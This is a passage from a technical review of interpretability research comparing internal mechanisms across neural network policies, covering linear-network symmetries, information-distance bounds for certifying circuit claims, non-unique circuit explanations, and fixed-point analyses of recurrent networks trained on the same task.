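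Restricting the search keeps it safe but also keeps it near what is already known. Tenedini and colleagues found this limit when they trained agents by adjusting only the latent code. In seven of eight tasks, their method learned faster than all the standard algorithms they tried, although it did not always reach the best possible result. It failed to learn to keep the car high up, which was the rare behaviour in the training set. A search of the latent space can recombine and interpolate the behaviours in a collection, but there is little reason to expect it to find a new one.

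### Behavioural axes and internal units

The axis (1, 1, −1) comes from action probabilities alone, so it cannot contain information about units. For instance, the adding networks A and B would occupy the same point in any behavioural subspace, although the second hidden unit affects the output of only one of them.

The axis describes how the four policies differ from one another. An individual policy need not contain a part that corresponds to the axis, and an intervention inside a policy need not move that policy along it. For example, Policy 1 could be built in two ways that behave identically. One version stores the number t = 0.4 and computes all three probabilities from it, so lowering t to 0.2 turns it into Policy 2. The other stores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 separately and has no part that corresponds to t. Changing its second entry to 0.5 gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which is not on the axis.

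Learned codes do not close this gap, and in some respects they widen it. Tenedini and colleagues deliberately leave weights out of their training objective, so a decoded policy may work quite differently from an original that behaves the same way. In the method of Li and colleagues, the original policies have their own weights, while all the decoded ones are the same network with a different code as input. Changing the code steers the decoder's behaviour, much as one can steer a robot policy through its noise input. This gives a new policy with the wanted behaviour, but it leaves the original policy unchanged and does not show where one could intervene in it.

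Whether policies that are close together in a behavioural subspace also tend to share a mechanism is an empirical question. Tenedini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both construct such a space but do not test this, and Kanervisto and colleagues, Hussing and colleagues, and Kang and Narasimhan compare policies only by their behaviour. A direct test would take separately trained policies with nearly the same code, change the activations in one, and check whether a fixed translation of that change has the same effect in the others. It would also need pairs of policies with distant codes for comparison, since networks with the same architecture and training may resemble each other internally even when they behave differently.

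## What proofs say behaviour and internal measurements can establish

Whether two particular policies share a mechanism is a question for experiments, but proofs can tell us which experiments are able to answer it. The simplest proofs concern two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden vector W₁x, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, and for any invertible matrix Q,

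W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁).

Replacing the weights W₁ and W₂ with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ is a change of directions, like the one that relates the adding networks A and B. There are infinitely many invertible matrices Q, so every linear function has infinitely many internal versions.

Braun and colleagues show that the freedom is even larger than this equation suggests. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights multiply it by zero or cancel it out. In one example, the task is to learn the positions of items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that make the items' hidden activations together form a picture of an elephant, while the outputs remain as accurate as a linear network can produce.

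Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers and behave differently. If the hidden layer holds x₁ and x₂, one network's output weights can add them while the other's subtract them.

This is a problem for anyone who compares hidden layers to find out whether two networks compute the same function. A common method is to check how well the activations of one network linearly predict those of the other. When Braun and colleagues tried this on linear networks, the score was only slightly higher on average for networks that computed the same function. It depended mostly on how much irrelevant information each hidden layer carried, because a layer with a lot of it can predict a layer with little, but not the reverse.

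### How noise narrows the choice

Separately trained networks often end up with similar representations, so something must favour certain representations over others. In a linear network, the reason can't be good performance on new data or robustness to input noise, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights could be the reason, because it also depends on the individual matrices W₁ and W₂.

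Take a network with one hidden unit that multiplies its input by 4. It can use the weights 2 and 2, or the weights 40 and 0.1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input, the variance of the output is 0.16 in both versions. If we add the same noise to each weight instead, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

0.01·w₁² + 0.01·w₂² + 0.0001,

which is about 0.08 for the balanced version and about 16 for the other one.

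Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from a constant, the error from suitably scaled weight noise grows with the total squared size of the hidden activations and the output weights. In the networks that minimise this error, the task determines how similar the hidden vectors of any two training inputs are. One can still rotate the whole hidden layer, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. So even in this favourable case, the theory determines the layer's geometry but not what any individual unit does.

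These theorems cover only two-layer linear networks. Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They could rearrange its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also rebuilt such networks without changing the function they compute, for example by rescaling units or adding idle ones. Most of the rebuilt versions lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights. These results don't prove that training selects robust solutions. Braun and colleagues think it often does, because common training methods tend to favour small weights, but they regard this as a bias of those methods, not a general principle.

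### Information distance

He and colleagues use a single quantity to work out how many internal measurements a claim about mechanism requires. In their framework, a mechanism θ is the complete rule by which a system's internal state changes. The researcher has a fixed list of possible experiments, each specifying what to set and what to record. A claim is a one-sided statement about the mechanism, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer". A certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

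The information distance is

D*(θ) = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms for which the claim is false, wₐ is the share of trials that the researcher spends on experiment a, and Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of that experiment's results. KL is the same divergence that Hussing and colleagues use to compare action probabilities. The sum is the average evidence per trial against one rival mechanism. The minimum picks the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum picks the best way of dividing up the trials. (Strictly speaking, the minimum is an infimum, so it also covers rivals that come arbitrarily close.)

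If D* = 0, the available experiments cannot establish the claim at any sample size. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α)/D*

trials. The reason is fairly intuitive. With α = 0.05 the evidence has to reach odds of about 20 to 1, the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and each trial contributes D* on average. If D* is 0.01 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms), the minimum is 3/0.01, or about 300 trials. A better experiment with D* = 0.1 would cut this to 30.

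He and colleagues prove that a suitable test reaches this minimum as α approaches zero, even when the mechanism is not known in advance. In their audits of circuits with known properties at α = 0.05, the test required between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

### Two systems with the same output

D* can be 0 even for systems with very different internal organisation. He and colleagues construct two systems, each with four units that are either on or off. One is recurrent, and each of its units turns on when an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. The other is a chain in which the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before it, with more frequent errors. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later.

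In the recurrent system, the signal travels from unit 1 through the other three units and back to unit 1. The starting states of those three cancel out because each affects exactly two of the three signals that unit 1 receives. In the chain, the signal reaches unit 3 through two copying steps. With the error rates that He and colleagues chose, the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both systems, whatever the other units' starting states.

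He and colleagues want to establish a claim about integrated information, φ, which measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would disappear if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. φ comes from a contested theory of consciousness, and they use it as a hard test case without defending the theory. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain, because the chain can be cut without losing any of this influence. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at this delay can never certify that the recurrent system has positive φ.

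Recording one internal unit is enough to tell the recurrent system from the chain. After one step, unit 2 reflects units 1, 3 and 4 in the recurrent system but only unit 1 in the chain. If the experimenter starts trials from all 16 possible states and uses a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the expected evidence from unit 2 reaches 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

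He and colleagues prove that, for any one delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with φ = 0 and the same input-output behaviour at that delay. This is much weaker than full agreement, because the two networks may behave differently at other delays. Behavioural tests at the chosen delay therefore cannot distinguish them, but the theorem leaves open whether a richer experiment could.

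Internal access can also be incomplete. If one of the four units goes unrecorded, systems whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical data, and any valid 95% interval must have an expected width of at least 1.02 bits. Such an interval is almost useless, because the largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits. In a five-unit system with two unrecorded units, the data depend only on the product of those units' reliabilities (scaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect). Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording lasts. A single intervention on one of the unrecorded units removes this ambiguity.

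### Equal paths, different use of information

A richer behavioural experiment can control what a policy has seen before it acts. Suppose an agent sees a signal indicating which of two goals will be rewarded, and later reaches a junction that looks the same in both cases. If the signal points left in every episode we observe, a policy that remembers the signal and turns accordingly can take the same path as one that always turns left.

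*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* defines a measure of this difference. The experimenter produces each signal in turn, brings the agent to the same observation, and adds up the differences between its action probabilities:

d(π) = Σₐ |π(a | junction, after signal 0) − π(a | junction, after signal 1)|.

The policy that remembers has d = 2, and the one that always turns left has d = 0. A low d limits how robust a policy can be. If the two signals require different actions and a wrong action lowers the return by at least Δ, a policy with d ≤ ε has a worst-case return of at most V − (Δ/2)(1 − ε). Here V is the best possible return, and the worst case is over how often each signal occurs. With V = Δ = 1, a policy that ignores the signal has a worst-case return of at most 0.5.

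For example, in a small grid-world experiment, a policy that ignored the signal had a high return when one goal gave a reward in 90% of episodes. Its return fell sharply when that goal gave a reward in only 10% of episodes, while the return of the policy that used the signal remained stable.

The measure also shows that averaging policies can remove their dependence on the signal. If one policy follows the signal and another does the opposite, an equal mixture of the two turns left half the time after either signal, so it ignores the signal even though both policies use it. Training can also weaken the dependence. In another experiment, a recurrent policy learned first with both modes equally common, then with one mode occurring 98% of the time. Its dependence on the earlier signal shrank while its return in the more common mode stayed stable.

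None of these tests requires access to the policy's memory, because the signals are inputs. The tests support the case for better behavioural testing, but they can't show how a policy stores the signals.

### Margins and cliffs

He and colleagues show that a claim is often no easier to establish when it is true by a wide margin. To compute φ, one considers every way of cutting the system, selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, and reports that cut's total loss. Suppose one cut severs a single connection and loses 0.3 bits, while another severs three connections and loses 0.9 bits. Both lose 0.3 bits per connection, so a tiny change in the mechanism can switch the selection from the first to the second and triple the reported value.

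Such jumps, or cliffs, are common. In a scan of 400 random networks, He and colleagues found 849 cliffs, nearly all of which changed φ by at least a quarter. Near one cliff, φ exceeds 0.5 by about 0.39 bits however close the system is to the edge. But the information distance shrinks with the distance h to the edge, as D* = 0.594h². Testing the claim φ > 0.5 at α = 0.05 therefore requires at least about 3,150 trials at h = 0.04 and about 50,400 at h = 0.01.

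Even a model that fits the data well can give an inaccurate φ. He and colleagues fitted models that predicted the systems' transitions almost perfectly, and 1% of those models gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20%.

### How many parts carry the answer

Researchers also select a circuit size and then report it. For a set S of units or attention heads, let μ_S be the probability that an interchange intervention on S makes the output follow the other input. The circuit size at threshold τ is the number of units or heads in the smallest set with μ_S above τ.

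He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a binary sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At τ = 0.9, the circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They also measured GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each intervention replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last word with their outputs for a sentence that repeats Mary instead of John. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the answer for that other sentence.

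| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads (μ) | Best three heads (μ) | Heads needed, τ = 0.9 | Heads needed, τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

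The last column covers only each model's 14 most influential heads, while the column for τ = 0.9 holds for all 144.

Models with equal accuracy can have circuits of different sizes, but the table is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it may appear. GPT-2 small had a different training recipe from the others. The five models that differ only in seed all need two heads at τ = 0.9. They split into two groups only at τ = 0.95, and their best pairs all score within a narrow range, from 0.905 to 0.975. In four of the five, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10; in the fifth, the heads are in layers 8 and 9. Head numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so these pairs could well be versions of one arrangement. During the second half of one model's training, its circuit size at τ = 0.95 went from two heads to three and back while its accuracy barely changed.

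Circuit size also depends on the choice of units. Networks A and B run the same algorithm, but the sum occupies both hidden units in A and only one in B.

The number of interventions needed to establish a circuit size depends on how far the best set lies above the threshold. At τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the minimum is 293 interventions if the best set exceeds the threshold by four percentage points, and 5,230 if it exceeds it by one. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test needed a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair is well above 0.9, but 72,728 for seed 343.

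Researchers usually skip this kind of test and compare a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts directly with the threshold. He et al. found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own test accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 attempts.

### Certifying claims about larger models

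He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the sentence completion above, naming a country's capital, and multiple choice. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot, and registered both the claims and how much testing they expected the claims to need. They ran the live interventions only after registering, each on a fresh pair of prompts.

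He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the registered 80% interval for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the circuit size at τ = 0.9 was exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. The researchers also certified claims about the internal basis of refusal, and concluded that a model's refusal rate does not show what its refusals depend on.

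To show that the smallest sufficient set has exactly k heads, one has to find a set of k heads that suffices and rule out every smaller set. Two failures are enough to rule out a set, because one that succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model has 576 heads, which form 165,600 pairs, and ruling out all the pairs took about 331,000 interventions. There are almost 32 million sets of three heads, so ruling those out at the same rate would take over 60 million interventions.

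The success rate of 220 out of 223 is for preselected claims. He and colleagues registered claims whose best set had already cleared the threshold in the pilot, and ran the tests they expected to be feasible. The result shows that the method can confirm claims that are probably true using a predictable amount of resources. It doesn't estimate how often researchers are right about circuits in general.

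Each certificate also covers only the success rate of swapping certain heads at the last word of a prompt, averaged over prompts from a fixed generator with one-token answers. It doesn't establish what the heads compute, or what would happen with other kinds of prompts. He and colleagues could calculate everything exactly only for very small systems, such as those with four or five binary units. For the large models, the theory covers only the success rates of chosen sets of parts, not the complete mechanism. So it doesn't prove whether a large policy contains some further mechanism outside the tested claim.

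### Several perfect explanations of one network

The certificates test whether a given claim is true. A separate problem is that several conflicting explanations of the same network can all pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Researchers can explain such a network by finding a circuit first and then interpreting its units, or by starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it fits. Méloux and colleagues tried both and found that neither gave a unique answer at any stage.

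| What turned out not to be unique | Test that each candidate passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed | 85 circuits |
| The interpretation of one circuit | Every unit's activation is consistent with a logic gate | About 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Interventions on the network have exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts | Both of the two candidates tried |
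| The location of one algorithm | The same interventions | 159 locations in total for the two candidates |

Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". A single unit can also have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is x₁ + x₂, so that it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we count any activation above 0 as "on", the unit computes "or". If we count only activations above 1 as "on", it computes "and". Both interpretations fit the unit, but our interpretation of the next layer has to be consistent with the one we choose.

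This example also suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from the method. Both readings divide a graded value into two categories, while the description "counts the ones" would cover both readings. Two binary inputs also give only four cases in which an interpretation can fail, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for fitting algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Large policies have far more units than these networks but also have to compute far more, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

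Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are only three units wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Preferring the smallest circuit, an obvious remedy, singled out one explanation in the GPT-2 experiments of He and colleagues, but Méloux and colleagues report that it didn't in their networks. In each of the five seed models that He and colleagues tested, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passed the threshold of 0.9. The results are compatible because He and colleagues asked only which heads carry the answer, while Méloux and colleagues also asked which algorithm the parts implement.

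The ambiguity is a bigger problem for understanding a network than for controlling it. When a unique explanation matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

### Comparing families of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that one interpretation can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many interpretations. They therefore propose comparing families of networks instead of single circuits. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

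Their procedure works as follows:

1. For each of the two networks, make variants by changing parts that lie outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
2. Check whether each network's hidden activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network.
3. Repeat this n times, with one comparison for each network per round, and count the number of times s that a network is at least as close to its own variant.

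The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the two families are indistinguishable, each network is closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n and the score are both near 1. If every network is closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. The score was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also seems to reflect how similar two procedures are.

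They then studied language models that complete sentences with an indirect object. Earlier research had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit for this task and that the Pythia family, a set of open models of many sizes, uses a different one. The average similarity scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. A few pairs didn't fit the pattern, such as the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and the medium GPT-2, which looked more alike than expected.

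If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But the method is partly circular, because making the variants requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues showed that there may be many valid circuits.

Sun and Toneva also prove that similarity between hidden layers puts an upper and a lower limit on how far apart two interpretations can be. The limits are tight only if one can approximately calculate the output from each hidden layer by a linear map, and the hidden layer from the output. The second condition excludes layers with a lot of irrelevant information, the kind that made comparisons misleading in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. The upper limit also becomes loose when an interpretation is very abstract. For example, almost any accurate network implements the interpretation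 "gives the right answer", so sharing such an interpretation is little evidence that two networks work alike.

### Different circuits from one mechanism

So far, we have treated a circuit as something that a network either contains or doesn't. In practice, researchers find circuits in language models with search algorithms, and the search itself can produce differences between the circuits they find. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task. A model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the beginning of the first sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were.

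They used five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran the search three times on each of five datasets, four from single frequency bands and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections one at a time as long as the model's output changes by less than a set amount.

Circuits for different frequency bands differed in their connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences don't show that the models process rare and common words differently, because connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also returned different circuits that worked equally well.

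A likely explanation is redundancy. If two connections can do the same job, the search can remove either one, and a small difference in the data determines which. The search then returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

This conclusion depends on the tests being able to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran them on small models trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. The negative result is still limited, because the tests could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and didn't measure specialisation at particular word positions or among features within a component.

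A circuit's measured accuracy also depends heavily on how it is tested. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection from every part of the circuit. The looser test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher, which made incomplete circuits look complete and hid the differences between them.

### Consistency and specificity

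The level of detail also affects the conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose that a useful circuit for a task should be consistent, meaning mostly the same parts matter across examples, and specific, meaning other tasks rely on different parts. They tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters.

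For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the layers of neurons between the attention layers) and once with individual neurons.

With large components, the circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to their tasks. A median of 88.6% of the components selected for each example belonged to the task's circuit. However, Li and Subramani found that the loss of accuracy from disabling a task's own circuit differed by only 0.7 percentage points from the average loss from disabling other tasks' circuits. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so disabling any one circuit reduced accuracy on all the tasks.

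With individual neurons, the pattern reversed. Disabling a task's own circuit did far more damage than disabling another task's, but the median example had only 3.9% of its selected neurons in the task's circuit. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same model has a stable, dedicated mechanism for the same task, just because one studied components and the other studied neurons.

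These figures come from one method of scoring importance. When Li and Subramani used a second method, the gap in specificity for large components rose to 5.4 points. The two methods also identified different components as important. The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in at least one of them. For the same model and task, the average overlap between the two methods' component circuits was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the first method's circuits for two different tasks. Before treating a difference between two policies' circuits as a difference in mechanism, a researcher should therefore check how much a single policy's circuits vary with the method and the level of detail.

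## Experiments that train many networks on the same task

The circuits found in even a single policy depend on the method used to find them, so a difference between two policies means little until we know how much difference is normal. Researchers can measure the normal variation by training many networks on one task, keeping those that perform equally well, and examining them all with the same method. The networks may differ only in their random seed, as in He and colleagues' comparison of circuit sizes, or also in architecture or training history. Networks that earn similar rewards can still behave differently. Hussing and colleagues' cheetahs did so with different gaits, and policies that move differently may well differ internally too.

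Most of these experiments use recurrent networks, because neuroscientists train such networks as models of brain circuits. A recurrent network has a hidden state h, which it updates at each time step from its previous state and the current input x:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t).

The network's output is a weighted sum of the entries of h_t. Researchers usually train the network to reproduce a target output rather than to collect reward, but like any policy with memory, it maps a history of observations to a response.

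### What each comparison can detect

| What researchers compare | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any change in a connection | Reordering the units counts as a large difference |
| Representational geometry (how well a linear map aligns the activations) | Information that two networks arrange differently | Idle activity and architecture affect the score |
| Fixed points of the hidden state | Different ways of storing information | Says little about states that keep changing |
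| Behaviour on untrained inputs | Differences that the training data left open | Does not locate the cause |

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A network with a single unit and the rule h → tanh(2h) has three fixed points, at 0 and roughly ±0.96. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and on towards 0.96, so the fixed point at 0 is unstable and the other two are stable. The two stable points let the network store one bit, because a strong positive pulse leaves the state near 0.96, where it stays until a negative pulse pushes it across zero.

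Suppose a second network does the same thing but stores h³ in place of h. No linear map aligns the two sets of activations exactly, so the two networks differ on a geometric measure. The second network still has three fixed points, with the unstable one in the middle. Comparing fixed points therefore ignores more than comparing geometry does, so networks match more easily on their fixed points.

### The same fixed points in different architectures

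*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest early experiment of this kind. The experiment covered every combination of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. Training each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds gave 2,880 networks per task, all of which reached a low error.

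One task was a three-bit memory. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random on three input channels, and each of three outputs has to hold the value of the last pulse from its own channel. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of outputs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them routed the network's state from corner to corner.

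To compare these arrangements, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network into a graph by starting its state slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recording which fixed point it moved to. The graphs were very similar for all the architectures. They also compared the geometry of the networks' activity, by keeping the main components of each network's activity and finding the linear combinations that correlate best between networks, but by this measure the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. In one comparison, trained and untrained networks of the same type were more alike than trained networks of different types, so high geometric similarity can reflect a shared architecture more than a shared solution.

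Another task was to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. For each input, the state circled a single fixed point, again in every architecture, with small but systematic differences in the frequency at which the state naturally oscillates near that point.

The agreement is slightly weaker than it sounds because, for the memory task, the researchers discarded networks that did not have the most common number of fixed points. These were less than 10% of the population, but they were the networks most likely to have a different arrangement.

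### Different solutions to timing tasks

Two years later, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical training settings. Their simplest case has two neurons, whose state x changes according to

dx/dt = −x + W·tanh(x).

The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Training adjusts only the four numbers in W. In some of the 10,000 trained networks, the state settles at a stable fixed point near the target. In others, it follows a closed loop that passes close to the target, or it passes through the target once and then decays to zero. All of these networks are correct at time 10, and their differences show only if they are run for longer.

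The larger experiments covered three tasks, with 400 networks for each. In one of them, a network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 steps apart, and has to produce an output (Go) after waiting the same number of steps again. Turner and colleagues describe two networks that do this in different ways:

- In one network, the state after Ready moves along a path that ends in the output. The Set pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on the same path, and it then runs to the end.
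- In the other, the state follows a nearly circular path after Ready, and Set sends it to a separate region that times the second interval.

Within the training range, both networks produce Go at the right time. If Set comes too late, the first network's state reaches the end of its path, and the network responds before Set arrives. The second network's circular path is a closed loop, so a very long wait can leave the network in the same state as a shorter one.

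In another task, networks judge which of two pulses was stronger. Some store the strength of the first pulse in a nearly stationary state, and others store it in a loop. The loops do not visibly affect the output during training, but the output begins to oscillate when the pulses are stronger and the delays longer. In the remaining task, networks compare two time intervals, and the relation between internal activity and behaviour outside the training range was less clear.

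For each task, Turner and colleagues reduced each of the 400 networks to a graph of its distinct states and the inputs that lead from one state to another. They found only a few different graphs among the 400, and they could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on ordinary trials. This is encouraging for auditors because it means internal measurements on familiar inputs give some information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

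Turner and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the 2019 experiment to the choice of tasks and their use of unexpected inputs. This seems right, because remembering three bits for an unknown length of time almost requires eight stable states, whereas a timing task depends on how the state moves, and the training data do not specify what should happen after step 50. These networks agree only on the states they visited in training.

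According to *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026), Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of divergence as behavioural degeneracy, which they define as the variability of a group of trained recurrent networks' responses to inputs from outside the training distribution.

How much freedom the training target leaves also matters. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons each to switch between four rhythms, from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second, after a brief input pulse. They found three ways of switching. Different neurons can become active, a shift in average activity can change the frequency at which the same neurons oscillate, or the neurons can change their relative timing so that some of their oscillations cancel in the average. The mechanism used for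 a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs, but the slowest rhythm had its own distinct population of neurons in every run. Training scored only the share of the output's power within the right frequency band, so the networks could produce different waveforms, and some of the internal variety may accompany differences in output.

### Solutions that ordinary training does not find

If all the networks in an experiment learn the same solution, either the task has only one good solution or the training method tends to produce one of several. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) distinguished between these possibilities by training networks to differ from one another.

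In their main task, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must output the running total of whichever signal the cue selects. They first trained 40 networks in the ordinary way, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 learned the same solution, which has a line of fixed points for each cue. The network's state moves along the line as the total changes and stays still when there is no input.

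They then trained a new network with the loss

L′ = L + λ·S,

where L is the error on the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S is the fraction of the first network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity. S leaves out the activity that directly produces the output, because any two networks that solve the task must have that in common. The direction of prediction is important. If the penalty instead measured how well the old network predicts the new one, the new network could contain a copy of the old solution and hide it under a large amount of irrelevant activity. This is the same asymmetry that misled the linear comparisons of Braun and colleagues.

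The new network solved the task with oscillations. It still had fixed points, but they were unstable, and its state did not stay at them to store the total. In the three-bit memory task, the penalty also produced networks that stored memories without stable fixed points. On a measure of how similar two systems' dynamics are, the alternative solutions differed much more from the ordinary networks than the ordinary networks did from one another. Qian and Pehlevan report that the alternatives sometimes performed better under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

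Standard training finds the eight stable states of the 2019 experiment, but a network can also remember three bits in other ways. Researchers can therefore use agreement among networks to learn how networks trained in the usual way tend to work, but not to rule out an unusual mechanism in a particular policy, especially if someone may have trained the policy to have one.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, explain why training leads to this choice in an even simpler task. The network receives one number as a brief pulse and has to output it after a delay τ, with no constraint on its output at other times. Infinitely many linear networks can do this. The one with the smallest weights keeps the number in a single persistent direction of activity, and ordinary training also tends to produce small weights. The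 networks with the least total activity instead pass the number through many directions in turn and amplify it just before it is due. Their total activity is at least τ/N, where N is the number of units, so doubling the number of units halves the minimum.

The low-activity networks were the most sensitive to noise, which gives a designer a further reason to prefer one solution over another. Interpreting a network by its most active directions can also mislead, because in these networks those directions were not the ones that most influenced the output. A principal component analysis that discarded the small components would have removed what the output depended on. The mathematics applies to linear networks, but nonlinear ones showed the same tendencies.

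### Cycles in recurrent policies

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that act on an environment, unlike the networks described so far. (They are a different group from Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, who searched a latent space of policies.) Some of Li and Wu's policies navigated 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the nine squares around them, and others played simple video games. The researchers trained the policies with either PPO or evolution strategies, a kind of evolutionary algorithm. The architectures ranged from a plain recurrent network to Mamba, a more recent design for processing sequences.

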